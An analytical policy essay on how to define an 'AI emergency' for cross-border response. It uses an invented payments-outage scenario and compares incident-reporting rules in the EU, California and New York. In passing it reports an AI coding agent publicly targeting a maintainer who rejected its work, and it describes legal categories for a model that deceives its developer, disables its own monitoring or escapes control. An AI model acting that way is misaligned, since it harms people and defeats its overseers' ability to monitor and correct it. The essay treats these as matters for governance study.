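# Defining an AI Emergency for International Response

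## What a definition of an AI emergency has to settle

An AI emergency is an extraordinary event that involves or may involve artificial intelligence, risks severe harm across borders, and exceeds what any one state can handle. Most AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system leads to harm, fall far short of that. A definition matters because it sets the point at which governments stop responding to an event separately and start responding together. The main difficulty is timing, since in the first hours nobody may know whether AI was involved, and proof may come weeks later or never.

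In an invented case, card payments begin to fail in one country at ten on a Friday morning, and within the hour they are failing in two of its neighbours. Shops and pharmacies take cash or turn people away. All three countries route their card payments through the same company, whose data centre is in one of them. The company's engineers see three possible causes. The software update they installed overnight may be faulty. The odd logins their security staff noticed on Thursday could mean a criminal attack. Since the spring, the company has also let an AI agent, a program that takes actions by itself instead of only answering questions, decide how to route traffic when a line gets crowded. The agent may have malfunctioned. At eleven o'clock nobody can rule out any of the three.

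### Four questions that are easy to run together

Whether the payments failure is an AI emergency depends on how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether AI was involved, and who has the authority to say so.

Severity is the easiest to assess early, because people can count its effects. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets rules for technology failures at financial firms, and *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists some of its thresholds: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, two or more member states, and a financial impact above €100,000. If the three countries belonged to the EU, the company could probably confirm the numbers of clients and countries within hours, but it would have to wait until Saturday to confirm the duration. It could measure all of these without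 knowing what went wrong. But the thresholds are low, and €100,000 is a trivial sum for an international emergency. The event's likely course matters more. A card outage that is a nuisance after an hour could leave people unable to buy food or medicine after three days. Judging severity therefore partly means forecasting, which is harder when nobody knows the cause.

A harm can cross a border without being an international emergency. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) counts an AI harm as cross-border when its impacts, scale or causal chain reach beyond one state's territory. That covers the Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, an American company, after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal, though no government would convene ministers over his case. At the other extreme, it covers catastrophes that would exceed the capacities of any single state.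 An emergency definition needs a threshold closer to that extreme, in which the harm spreads to another state or a state cannot contain it without another's help. The payments failure meets both conditions, since customers in all three countries cannot pay and two of the governments have no power over the data centre where the repair has to happen.

A definition also has to settle what role AI must play. At eleven o'clock the engineers consider the AI agent a credible possible cause, but nobody has confirmed it. A definition can handle this in several ways. It can exclude the event unless someone judges AI to have been a cause (a causation gate). It can ignore causes and look only at effects, such as the number of people or states hit (a cause-neutral trigger). Or it can let suspected AI involvement count, as Jon Truby has proposed.

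Finally, a definition has to settle who has authority. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether events have crossed it, can block joint action, as in climate negotiations. They want states to know well beforehand who will act, and with what powers, resources and expertise. Chatham House, the London policy institute, observes that in crises generally, an authority can decide quickly when people recognise it as legitimate, but the response fragments or stalls when they contest it.

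Some governments have begun to settle this domestically. China now classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025). But a national plan settles only who acts inside one country. None of the three governments in the payments case can declare an emergency for the other two. Within each country, the central bank, the cybersecurity agency and whoever oversees AI may all think they are responsible, or all think another body is.

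### The OECD's terms, and an event that fits none of them

Much of the existing vocabulary comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) draws on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws, and sorts events by whether harm has already happened.

The OECD defines an *AI incident* as an event or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can take four forms: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and damage to property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is defined the same way, except that the development, use or malfunction "could plausibly lead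 to" one of those harms. Near misses count as hazards. Neither definition mentions national borders, although the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a web page introducing the terms, lists local, national and international scale among the dimensions of harm.

The payments failure is the kind of harm an AI incident requires. Perset and Aranda note that critical functions commonly include the financial system, and they class financial losses as harm to property. But nobody can say that the event is an AI incident until someone establishes that the agent contributed. In the hazard definition, "plausibly" applies to the harm, so the definition covers a known AI system that might do damage. On Friday morning the damage is certain, but it is unclear whether AI contributed. Read literally, neither term covers the event until the investigation ends.

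This follows from the definitions' purpose more than from a flaw in them. The OECD wanted a common reporting framework and a monitor that collects incidents from public sources. A record of an incident can wait until the facts are known, but a government has to decide whether to telephone its neighbours before then.

The same paper also defines an *AI disaster*, a term much closer to an emergency. It is a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. Because every AI disaster is a serious AI incident, the term carries the same requirement that AI led to the harm. The definition of a serious incident also requires a disruption of infrastructure to be both serious and irreversible. A payments network outage that engineers fix after a weekend would fail that condition, however severe it was, though the losses might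 still qualify as serious harm to property. Each jurisdiction may also judge seriousness in its own way, so the three governments could classify the same outage differently.

More recent work adds the word "crisis". Gomez and colleagues credit Nguyen (2025), in an explainer for The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, with distinguishing AI incidents, emergencies and crises and with proposing crisis preparedness as a goal of governance. In the payments case, an incident might be the agent misrouting one bank's traffic for ten minutes. An emergency might be a failure across three countries that threatens basic supplies and is beyond the control of two of the governments. A crisis could follow if ordinary decision-making gave way. Chatham House describes authority temporarily concentrating in officials, regulators or technical experts who can bypass the usual vetoes. The emergency need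 not become a crisis if the company and three central banks restore card payments by evening.

### What failed, whether AI took part, and who is responsible

"Attribution" can mean any of three findings, and they tend to arrive at different times.

Suppose the engineers discover that something overwrote a routing table at 9.52. They now know what failed, but not whether an AI system took part, because the update, an intruder with a stolen password or the agent could have written to that table. If the logs then point to the agent, the update may still have given it bad data, or the intruder may have given it instructions. In each of these cases, responsibility might lie with the payments company, the firm that built the agent, the developer of the underlying model, or a criminal.

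One of the real cases that Gomez and colleagues examined shows that some of these findings can be made without the others. An AI coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. Gomez and colleagues describe the event as the work of an autonomous agent but list its operator and underlying model as unidentified.

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), which summarises a closed session of 36 experts from 12 countries, reports that investigators frequently cannot determine which system was involved, how someone had modified it, or where else it might be running. Confidentiality clauses make this worse. They typically keep developers and the companies that deploy their models from seeing each other's data, so each can plausibly blame the other.

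Responsibility usually takes longest to establish because it depends on law as well as facts. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives wrong health information, the company's liability is fairly clear, but the model developer's liability is legally unsettled. An emergency response cannot wait for that question to be resolved. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their test for escalating incidents, partly because responders can rarely determine it in the first assessment.

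The first response to the payments failure may not have to wait for any of these findings. Before noon, the company can roll back the update, cancel the suspicious logins and hand the agent's job to a human operator. Banks can switch to whatever offline procedures they have. But if engineers make all three changes at once, they may restore payments without learning which one worked, and the cause may then never be proven.

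Even if the early steps are the same whatever the cause, a suspicion that AI is involved is worth mentioning on the first day because it changes who needs a warning and what evidence must be preserved. Other companies may run the same agent, and a routine restart could erase the record of what the agent did and the exact version of the model if nobody saves them.

### False alarms and missed alarms

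A false alarm is an emergency response to an event that did not need one. For example, three governments might pull their ministers out of meetings and people might queue at cash machines before officials learn that the cause was an update engineers had already reversed. Governments may then respond more slowly to the next call. A missed alarm is a late or absent response to an event that did need one. Governments might treat Friday's outage as ordinary, and the agent that caused it might bring down payments somewhere else on Saturday.

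Neither term depends on whether the suspicion of AI was correct. If the outage overwhelmed three countries, the joint response was not a false alarm, even if criminals caused the outage rather than the agent. If the cards were working again by 11.15, an emergency summit would have been a false alarm, even if the agent did cause the outage.

How broadly an AI emergency is defined affects whether governments are more likely to miss one or raise a false alarm. The Future Society describes a similar problem in incident reporting, where rules that are too narrow overlook near misses and early warnings, and rules that are too broad overwhelm the people reading the reports with unimportant ones. It recommends a broad definition with duties that increase with severity, so that reporting is compulsory for severe incidents and voluntary for near misses. That approach seems right for emergencies too,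 because the harm a mistake does depends heavily on what a government does next.

### Notifying, declaring and coercing

Notifying means telling other governments or companies what has happened and what remains unknown. At 11.05 an official can tell them that card payments are down and that the cause could be an update, an intrusion or an AI agent. If the agent turns out not to be the cause, the official sends a correction.

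Declaring an emergency is a formal act by someone with the authority to do it. Depending on the rules, it may release money and staff or start a plan that the parties agreed on in advance. The public also learns from it that something is badly wrong, which in a payments failure could lead people to empty the cash machines.

Coercive measures force people to comply, for example by ordering every company that uses the agent to switch it off, or by seizing servers. These measures need legal powers, which two of the three governments don't have over the data centre. If the suspicion was mistaken, they also hurt people who did nothing wrong, since a hospital might depend on the same agent.

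A small pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, which rated steps governments can take against a set of imagined AI catastrophes, suggests that the safest steps are often not the most effective. Mobilising institutions and joint international action ranked near the top under almost every decision rule, including one limited to steps that help without backfiring badly. Under a rule limited to steps that decide the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing the deployment of an AI system qualified in 32%, the highest share. The team had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and treats the ranking as tentative. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat notification as a substitute for the power to shut a system down.

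It is also a reason to keep the thresholds separate. With a single threshold for all three acts, governments would either delay a phone call until they had enough evidence for a shutdown, or order a shutdown on evidence that justified only a call. Chatham House recommends "off-the-shelf" arrangements, drafted before a crisis so that nobody has to negotiate them from scratch during one. For the payments case, a modest version would be three phone numbers and a sentence, agreed in advance, stating that a call commits nobody to a declaration.

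## Jon Truby's proposal to count suspected AI involvement

In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, a December 2025 op-ed in TIME, Jon Truby proposed a definition that would let governments treat Friday's payments failure as an AI emergency before anyone knew whether the agent had caused it. Truby holds a UNESCO chair in AI law and sustainability at the National University of Singapore (NUS). He asks readers to imagine waking up to a flickering internet, failed card payments, ambulances heading to the wrong address and emergency broadcasts that nobody is sure they can trust. All of that would look like a generic outage or a security failure, and AI's part in it would become clear "only later, if at all".

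Truby offers this as a scenario and names no case in which it happened. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which did not involve AI, gives it some support. Chatham House reports that this ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, while the British media reported diverted ambulances and offline equipment with little idea of the source. A security researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name, before the attack was formally attributed to a group linked to North Korea. Hospital staff did know what kind of event they were in, because they could see a ransom demand on their screens, whereas in Truby's scenario they wouldn't.

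### What each part of the definition does

Truby defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that risks severe harm across borders, is "caused by" the development, use or malfunction of AI, and is more than any one country can cope with. He adds that the definition must also cover events in which AI involvement is only suspected or is one of several plausible causes.

The two sentences conflict if read literally, because "caused by" in the first would make causation a requirement and the second removes it. A treaty based on the op-ed would have to combine them, perhaps as "caused, or credibly suspected of having been caused, by". Copying only the first sentence would leave out suspected involvement, which is the point of the proposal.

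The term "extraordinary" excludes routine failures, though Truby does not quantify it. The phrase "development, use or malfunction" repeats the OECD's wording for AI incidents and covers more than broken software. A model could cause damage during testing, before it has any customers, or work as designed while a criminal uses it to attack a bank.

The word "risks" lets governments act before severe harm occurs, and the suspicion clause lets them act before they know whether AI is involved. The OECD's term for a hazard allows only for uncertainty about the harm. At eleven on Friday, nobody has gone hungry and the agent is one of three possible causes, but ministers who expected the outage to last for days could already invoke Truby's definition. The wording on capacity is stricter, because the event must actually exceed a country's capacity. Truby presumably means "risks" to apply to capacity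 too, since nobody can measure the strain on a country in the first hour.

The part about suspicion is the least finished, because Truby wants the agreed triggers to include criteria for when AI involvement is "credibly suspected" but doesn't supply any. His definition also contains two standards, plausible cause and suspicion, which could give different answers. An AI system might be a plausible cause merely because it was connected to whatever failed, but people would normally want some further reason to suspect it. For example, the payments agent is a plausible cause because it controls routing. Engineers would suspect it if they found that it had rewritten a routing table minutes before the failure.

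### The playbook

Truby believes that governments already have the legal tools for an AI emergency and need to agree on how and when to use them. He borrows from the rules for disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents. He also draws on telecommunications agreements, which remove legal barriers so that responders can quickly switch on emergency satellite equipment, and cybercrime conventions, which give police forces 24-hour contact points. His op-ed announced research, based on disaster law, into how such rules already contain the parts of an AI playbook.

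Truby worries about panic, and about a breakdown of trust and diplomacy while engineers are working on an incident. Someone has to decide that the incident has become an international emergency, speak to the public while false messages circulate, and keep governments in touch if their normal lines of communication are compromised. He doesn't think the engineers need help patching servers, because companies and cybersecurity agencies have their own manuals for that.

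On Friday morning, officials following his playbook would first check the outage against common triggers and a basic severity scale. If it qualified for an international alert, a global coordinator named in advance would convene the governments, with technical experts, police and disaster specialists in support. The payments company and the three governments would exchange essential information through compatible reporting systems, in minutes instead of days. If a rumour spread that the banks had lost people's savings, the authorities would answer it over authenticated analogue channels such as radio. They could also choose from a list of continuity and containment measures, which might include slowing high-risk AI services or switching critical infrastructure to manual control.

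Of these, the severity scale has the most obvious precedent. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that states coordinate their national AI risk classifications through multilateral consultation, and it cites the international scale for rating nuclear events as relevant experience. A common scale would let three governments describe one outage in the same terms. But it would measure only severity. Officials would need a separate way to express how strongly they suspected AI involvement, because a severe event with weak evidence calls for different steps from a moderate one with strong evidence.

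The cause can also affect which response is needed. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a forum post by someone with five years in emergency humanitarian work, points out that safety failures, malicious use and cascading technical faults may need fundamentally different protocols. Truby's playbook has to begin before anyone knows which of these is happening. That seems workable for the coordinator, the reporting and the broadcasts, which are useful in all three cases, but harder for containment. Switching off the payments agent would not stop an intruder, and if the agent was routing traffic around a faulty update, switching it off would make the outage worse.

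Much of the preparation would fall to individual countries. Truby wants each to name a round-the-clock AI emergency contact, check whether its emergency powers cover AI infrastructure, and register trusted senders and alert templates so that official messages still get through when systems are unstable. He also wants joint exercises that simulate disinformation waves, model failures and outages across several sectors.

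### The UN, or institutions that can start by themselves

Truby would place the system within the United Nations. He argues that an AI emergency would affect countries regardless of their alliances, and that a UN mechanism would include more countries than rival coalitions could, with less duplication. It could give technical help to countries that have little AI capacity of their own. It would also legitimize and limit extraordinary powers over networks that billions of people use.

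The evidence supports Truby on inclusion. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that existing international AI governance initiatives leave out 118 countries. They concede that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards, but see universal membership as the UN's advantage. They also report that the UN's new forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, meets for two days a year, does not negotiate, and received no new money from the UN's regular budget. It could discuss a definition of an AI emergency, but another body would have to handle emergency calls.

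In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) call for a new international AI agency, partly because they don't want a handful of companies or powerful states to decide the technology's direction. Truby expressly rejects a "new global super agency" and wants to link existing arrangements instead. A new agency could have staff on duty and a mandate written for AI, but governments would first have to negotiate its creation.

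Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) explains why that negotiation might take a long time. States seeking growth don't want regulation to slow it, and geopolitical rivals can't trust each other to keep to limits on military AI. Rapid progress may become politically feasible only once the harm from inaction is too great. The think tank therefore focuses on what people can prepare in the meantime.

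Part of its answer is to draft agreements before a crisis. A US-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, for example, was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. For such a draft to work, Chatham House says, states have to fix its scope and main obligations in advance, leave parts of it adaptable to the specific crisis, and be ready to use existing enforcement mechanisms. Governments still have to decide whether to use the draft when a crisis comes.

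Its other suggestion, that institutions can write their own protocols and activate them without waiting for states to agree, is more interesting for the first hours. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks involving AI, and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents. Such organisations can act when a crisis affects their mandate.

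This avoids much of the problem Truby set out to solve. A financial body could respond to the payments failure without first deciding whether the suspicion about the agent was credible, and treat the agent as one line of inquiry. But if the same agent also ran hospital bookings, the financial body would see only part of the event, and would probably have nobody to tell the health ministries what to look for.

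Truby and Chatham House both want to build on existing institutions, and one of Chatham House's two examples is a UN office. But Truby would begin with a shared definition, while Chatham House would let institutions prepare before there is one. Chatham House's approach looks quicker, but it leaves more of the work to existing groups of allies. It thinks the most feasible home for rapid-response teams is allied countries' AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, because those countries already trust one another and share intelligence. A country outside the alliance would presumably have to ask for help.

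Wherever the system sits, other people have to accept its authority. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new when WannaCry struck, but it could coordinate the response because people respected its technical skill. Even so, some hospital trusts had shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. The World Health Organization was in a weaker position during COVID-19. It had no means of enforcement, and Chatham House argues that the dispute over the virus's origins, along with politicised expertise and blame, kept governments from seeing the threat as shared.

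Truby's suspicion clause could discourage cooperation, because announcing that AI may be involved often points to a particular company and perhaps its home country. If an official said that a foreign developer's model was under suspicion, the developer's government might spend the day defending the company instead of helping. Truby's phrase "one of several plausible causes" is safer, because officials can publish the whole list of possible causes.

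### Would every large outage qualify?

More and more software contains AI or was written with its help, so people could suspect AI involvement in almost any large digital failure. In July 2024, a flawed update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. If this happened today, someone would ask whether a coding assistant had written the faulty code, and it might take days to find out. A coordinator who had to treat every such question as a possible emergency would soon have no time for actual AI emergencies.

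Truby's best reply is that suspicion is not enough by itself. The event must also be extraordinary, risk severe cross-border harm and exceed a country's capacity, and he expects most incidents will never reach that level. A bank app that failed for an afternoon would not qualify, even if the bank suspected AI. If an outage did meet the other conditions, governments would need to cooperate whatever the cause.

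The reply is good, but if severity, spread and capacity do all the filtering, the definition could drop AI and become a cause-neutral trigger. Suspicion would still be a reason to call AI specialists, issue warnings and save logs, because these steps impose little enough burden to take on weak evidence. Slowing down AI services across several countries is too disruptive for that. The other conditions don't justify it either, because a severe outage is no reason to restrict AI unless AI was involved. The objection therefore still applies to containment until someone writes the missing criteria. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes a test for deciding which incidents need an international response. Responders first determine whether AI was a cause, which avoids the problem but can mean waiting for an answer.

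### Emergency powers and pretexts

A more serious worry is that governments could use a loose definition as an excuse to restrict networks. Suppose a government facing large protests after a disputed election announces that AI-generated messages from abroad are flooding the country, declares an emergency and cuts off mobile internet. Under Truby's definition, it could claim that AI was a plausible cause without having to prove it. That claim would almost certainly be true of some of the angry messages sent in a week of protests.

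Several items in the playbook would be useful to such a government. A register of trusted senders helps people recognise a real flood warning, but whoever keeps it also decides who is left off. Truby includes disinformation surges among the smaller events that hint at what an AI emergency could look like, which brings political speech close to the definition. *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, from the Centre for International Law, NUS, summarises a second, later TIME op-ed in which he goes further on powers, calling for shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communication and containment. The single channel has an obvious purpose in the case he was writing about, a superintelligent system escaping human control, but the government facing protests could use it to silence everyone else.

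Truby insists that extraordinary powers be lawful, proportionate and reviewable, although he doesn't say who would review them. Chatham House gives more detail. It would have emergency powers start automatically under conditions defined in advance, with boundaries set by courts and strict transparency rules. Its examples of these powers are fairly modest, such as requesting data quickly on reasonable grounds or imposing temporary operational restrictions. Automatic activation takes the decision away from a minister who might want a pretext. It suits conditions that people can count, such as the number of customers who can't pay, but someone would still have to judge whether a suspicion of AI involvement is credible.

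One can also reply that governments will get these powers anyway. The Progressive's *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* (2026) criticizes California's and New York's AI safety measures for covering ongoing oversight but providing no emergency mechanisms. China's national emergency plan already covers AI security incidents, and *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) adds that a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025. A government that wants to cut off its internet can usually find a domestic law to cite. A shared international definition might make abuse easier to spot, since other states could point out that the harm was neither severe nor cross-border.

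That defence is only partly convincing. Court supervision works best in countries where governments are already least likely to abuse emergency powers, and an international label could make a shutdown look respectable. It would be safer if the definition conferred no domestic powers. Suspected AI involvement would then entitle a government to call its neighbours and ask for help, but any restriction on networks would need its own legal basis and stronger evidence. Truby's op-ed doesn't rule this out, but it uses one definition for the whole playbook, from the first alert to containment.

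### Whose capacity counts

Read strictly, the requirement that an event outstrip "any single country's capacity to cope" means that no country could handle the event alone. An AI failure that shut down payments in a rich country and its poor neighbour would not qualify if the rich country could cope on its own, even if the neighbour had run out of cash and had no engineers who understood the system.

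These differences in capacity are large. Camelli and de Mooij, citing the International Telecommunication Union, write that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while more than 150 countries have no AI computing hubs. So for many governments, the machines and most of the people who understand them would be abroad.

The best reply is that Truby can't have meant the strict reading. One of his reasons for choosing the UN is that it would provide technical help to countries without advanced AI capacity, and that help would be pointless if only events too big for the United States or China to handle counted. The definition would only need to say that the event exceeds the capacity of at least one affected state. The health rules avoid the problem by emphasising the need for international cooperation, as Völkerrechtsblog's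 *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) notes about the Ebola emergency declared in May 2026.

The amended wording would count more events as emergencies, since an outage that a larger state would fix within hours can overwhelm a small one. Most of these emergencies wouldn't need a worldwide alert. Chatham House suggests regional crisis hubs and shared forensic facilities that states with less capacity could rely on. For a poorer state, a few engineers lent within days might be enough.

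## What AI laws require companies to report, and how soon

A government can act on a suspicion that AI is involved in an incident only if someone tells it, and the first people to suspect this usually work for the companies that build or run the system. Four instruments, two in the European Union and two in American states, set out when AI companies must report an incident to a public authority.

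Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in its briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services as examples of high-risk uses. The class also includes AI built into certain regulated products. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, which other firms build into chatbots and agents, have a separate duty under the Act. Zhang and colleagues explain that these companies must show compliance, either by following a voluntary Code of Practice or in some other way.

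California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act now closely resembles California's law.

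| | EU AI Act, Articles 3(49) and 73 | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What counts** | "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm | Serious incidents, including infrastructure disruption and cybersecurity breaches | A "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds | The same four kinds |
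| **Must harm have occurred?** | Yes, though a breach of fundamental-rights law can be enough | Yes, though a serious cybersecurity breach can be enough | For three of the four kinds | For three of the four kinds |
| **Belief that starts the clock** | A "causal link" or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link"; after a death, "as soon as it suspects" one | No standard in Zhang and colleagues' account | "discovering the critical safety incident" | A "determination" or a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred |
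| **Deadline** | Immediately, and within 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, other periods for other harms | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury" | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risk |
| **Who receives the report** | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | The AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours, a suitable public authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services; within 24 hours, a suitable public authority |
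| **In force in December 2026?** | On paper, but probably with no systems to apply to | Yes | Yes | No, from 1 January 2027 |

### Most of the duties begin with harm

The definition in Article 3(49), which the European Commission (2025) repeats in draft guidance for companies, covers four harms: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not cover near misses.

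California's law is narrower in most respects. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, lists the four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) that results in death or injury; loss of control of a model that results in death or injury; a catastrophic risk that comes true and causes harm; and a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

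"Catastrophic risk" here means a risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or certain crimes with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

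Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that a developer must report before anyone is hurt. A developer might have to report a model that switched off its own monitoring during ordinary work and hid this, if the way it did so showed that catastrophic risk had materially increased. The developer would not have to report the same behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. Gomez and colleagues criticise the EU and California rules for requiring confirmed harm in most other cases.

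New York nearly had a broader rule. The first version of its RAISE Act, still on the State Senate's website, required only that a "safety incident" provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so a developer might have had to report a dangerous near miss. The 2026 amendment replaced that text with California's four kinds of incident.

Under California's SB 53, section 22757.13(c) of the Business and Professions Code requires companies to report incidents, and section 22757.11(d) defines which incidents count. Gomez and colleagues mistakenly cite section 1107 of the Labor Code, which protects whistleblowers and uses a slightly wider definition. That definition includes the theft of model weights even if it leads only to property damage. If a thief used stolen weights to empty bank accounts and nobody was injured, the theft would fit the whistleblower definition, but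 the developer would generally not have to report it.

SB 53's whistleblower rules also allow earlier warnings. They protect an employee who is responsible for assessing or managing these risks and has "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The employee can report that concern to the state attorney general or a federal authority before any harm occurs, when the company may have nothing it must report. But the rules don't require the employee to report, so an emergency system can't count on these warnings.

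### How sure the company must be

The European Commission's *Article 73* has the most detailed reporting rules. A provider must report a serious incident immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. It must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, whatever it has concluded by then. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link, and within ten days at the latest.

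The shortest deadline, two days, applies to incidents involving critical infrastructure, and the paragraph that sets it does not mention a causal link. The same deadline covers a widespread infringement, which is roughly a breach of EU law that affects people in several member states. Deaths must be reported on the lowest standard of proof, but the deadline for them is longer.

Article 73's outer limits run from the moment the company becomes aware of the serious incident, but an event is a serious incident only if an AI system directly or indirectly led to the harm. The article doesn't settle whether the company must know of the AI system's role before the limits start to run. In the payments case, a provider that knew about the outage but not about its agent's part in it could argue that they had not started. A regulator would probably reply that knowing about the harm is enough, because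 otherwise the outer limits would add little.

SB 53 refers only to "discovering" a critical safety incident and does not mention suspicion or likelihood. A cautious developer might report once it had strong evidence, but another could delay by saying it was still investigating and had not yet discovered an incident.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A developer therefore can't delay the deadline by putting off its conclusion. But the facts must support a reasonable belief in both the harm and the model's part in it, because a critical safety incident includes both.

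Suppose the payments engineers thought at eleven o'clock that there was a one-in-three chance the agent had caused the failure. They would suspect the agent, but they would hardly have a reasonable belief that it was the cause. It is less clear whether a one-in-three chance is a "reasonable likelihood", because the EU text doesn't define the phrase with a number. Finding that the agent had rewritten a routing table minutes before the failure would make the case for reporting much stronger under both standards, but a company that never checked the table might not meet either one.

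Both American laws also require a report within 24 hours when a developer finds that a critical safety incident could very soon kill or seriously injure someone. The rule mainly gives notice of further harm, not the early warning that an emergency system needs, because the event must already be a critical safety incident, and in most cases that means someone has already been hurt. Its main advantage is that the report goes to whichever public authority suits the danger, such as the police, instead of waiting for a regulator to read it.

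### Reporting before the facts are complete

Companies may be slow to report because they don't have all the facts, so Article 73(5) allows an initial report "that is incomplete, followed by a complete report". On the first day, a provider could state which system was running, what harm had occurred and why it thought the two were probably linked, then explain the technical cause later.

The American laws reach a similar result by requiring little information at first. California and New York require the date, a short and plain statement of what happened, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more may file an amended report, but neither law requires it. A developer that is still working out whether an event qualifies will struggle to give the reasons, so being allowed to file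 an incomplete report only helps a company that has already recognised an incident.

Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them. According to Zhang and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice adopts the principle that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Under that principle, a payments company that sued the developer of the model behind its agent could not treat the developer's early report as a confession. But the facts in the report could still count against the developer, and a voluntary code can't guarantee how every court will treat them.

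Article 73 contains no similar statement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a related provision, which preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for the harm. This helps a company defend itself after it has reported. Both states also exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which probably does more to reassure a company on the first day of an incident.

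Reporting early can also help preserve evidence. A provider investigating under Article 73 must tell the authorities, but need not wait for their permission, before it alters its system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The rule covers investigations, so it is less clear that it would stop the payments engineers from making an emergency repair that happened to erase the agent's record.

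### What applies in December 2026

The EU has delayed many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. High-risk systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those embedded in regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

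Under the amended timetable in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, with some exceptions. The exceptions don't include Article 73, but they do include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see which providers Article 73 could bind, so the most natural reading is that it will have no practical effect before December 2027.

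Even then, the Act will not cover many older systems. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply will come under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and users have until August 2030 to comply. If the payments agent were a high-risk system, the company could keep running the version it installed in the spring for years without having to report anything under Article 73.

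The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and providers have been subject to fines since 2 August 2026. Companies that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring it into compliance. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. The duties in force in December 2026 are therefore those on general-purpose models in the EU and on frontier developers in California. New York's take effect on 1 January 2027.

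The American penalties are small relative to large developers' revenue. California can fine a large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up to $1 million for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers must also report but do not face that penalty. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Why the payments failure might produce no AI report

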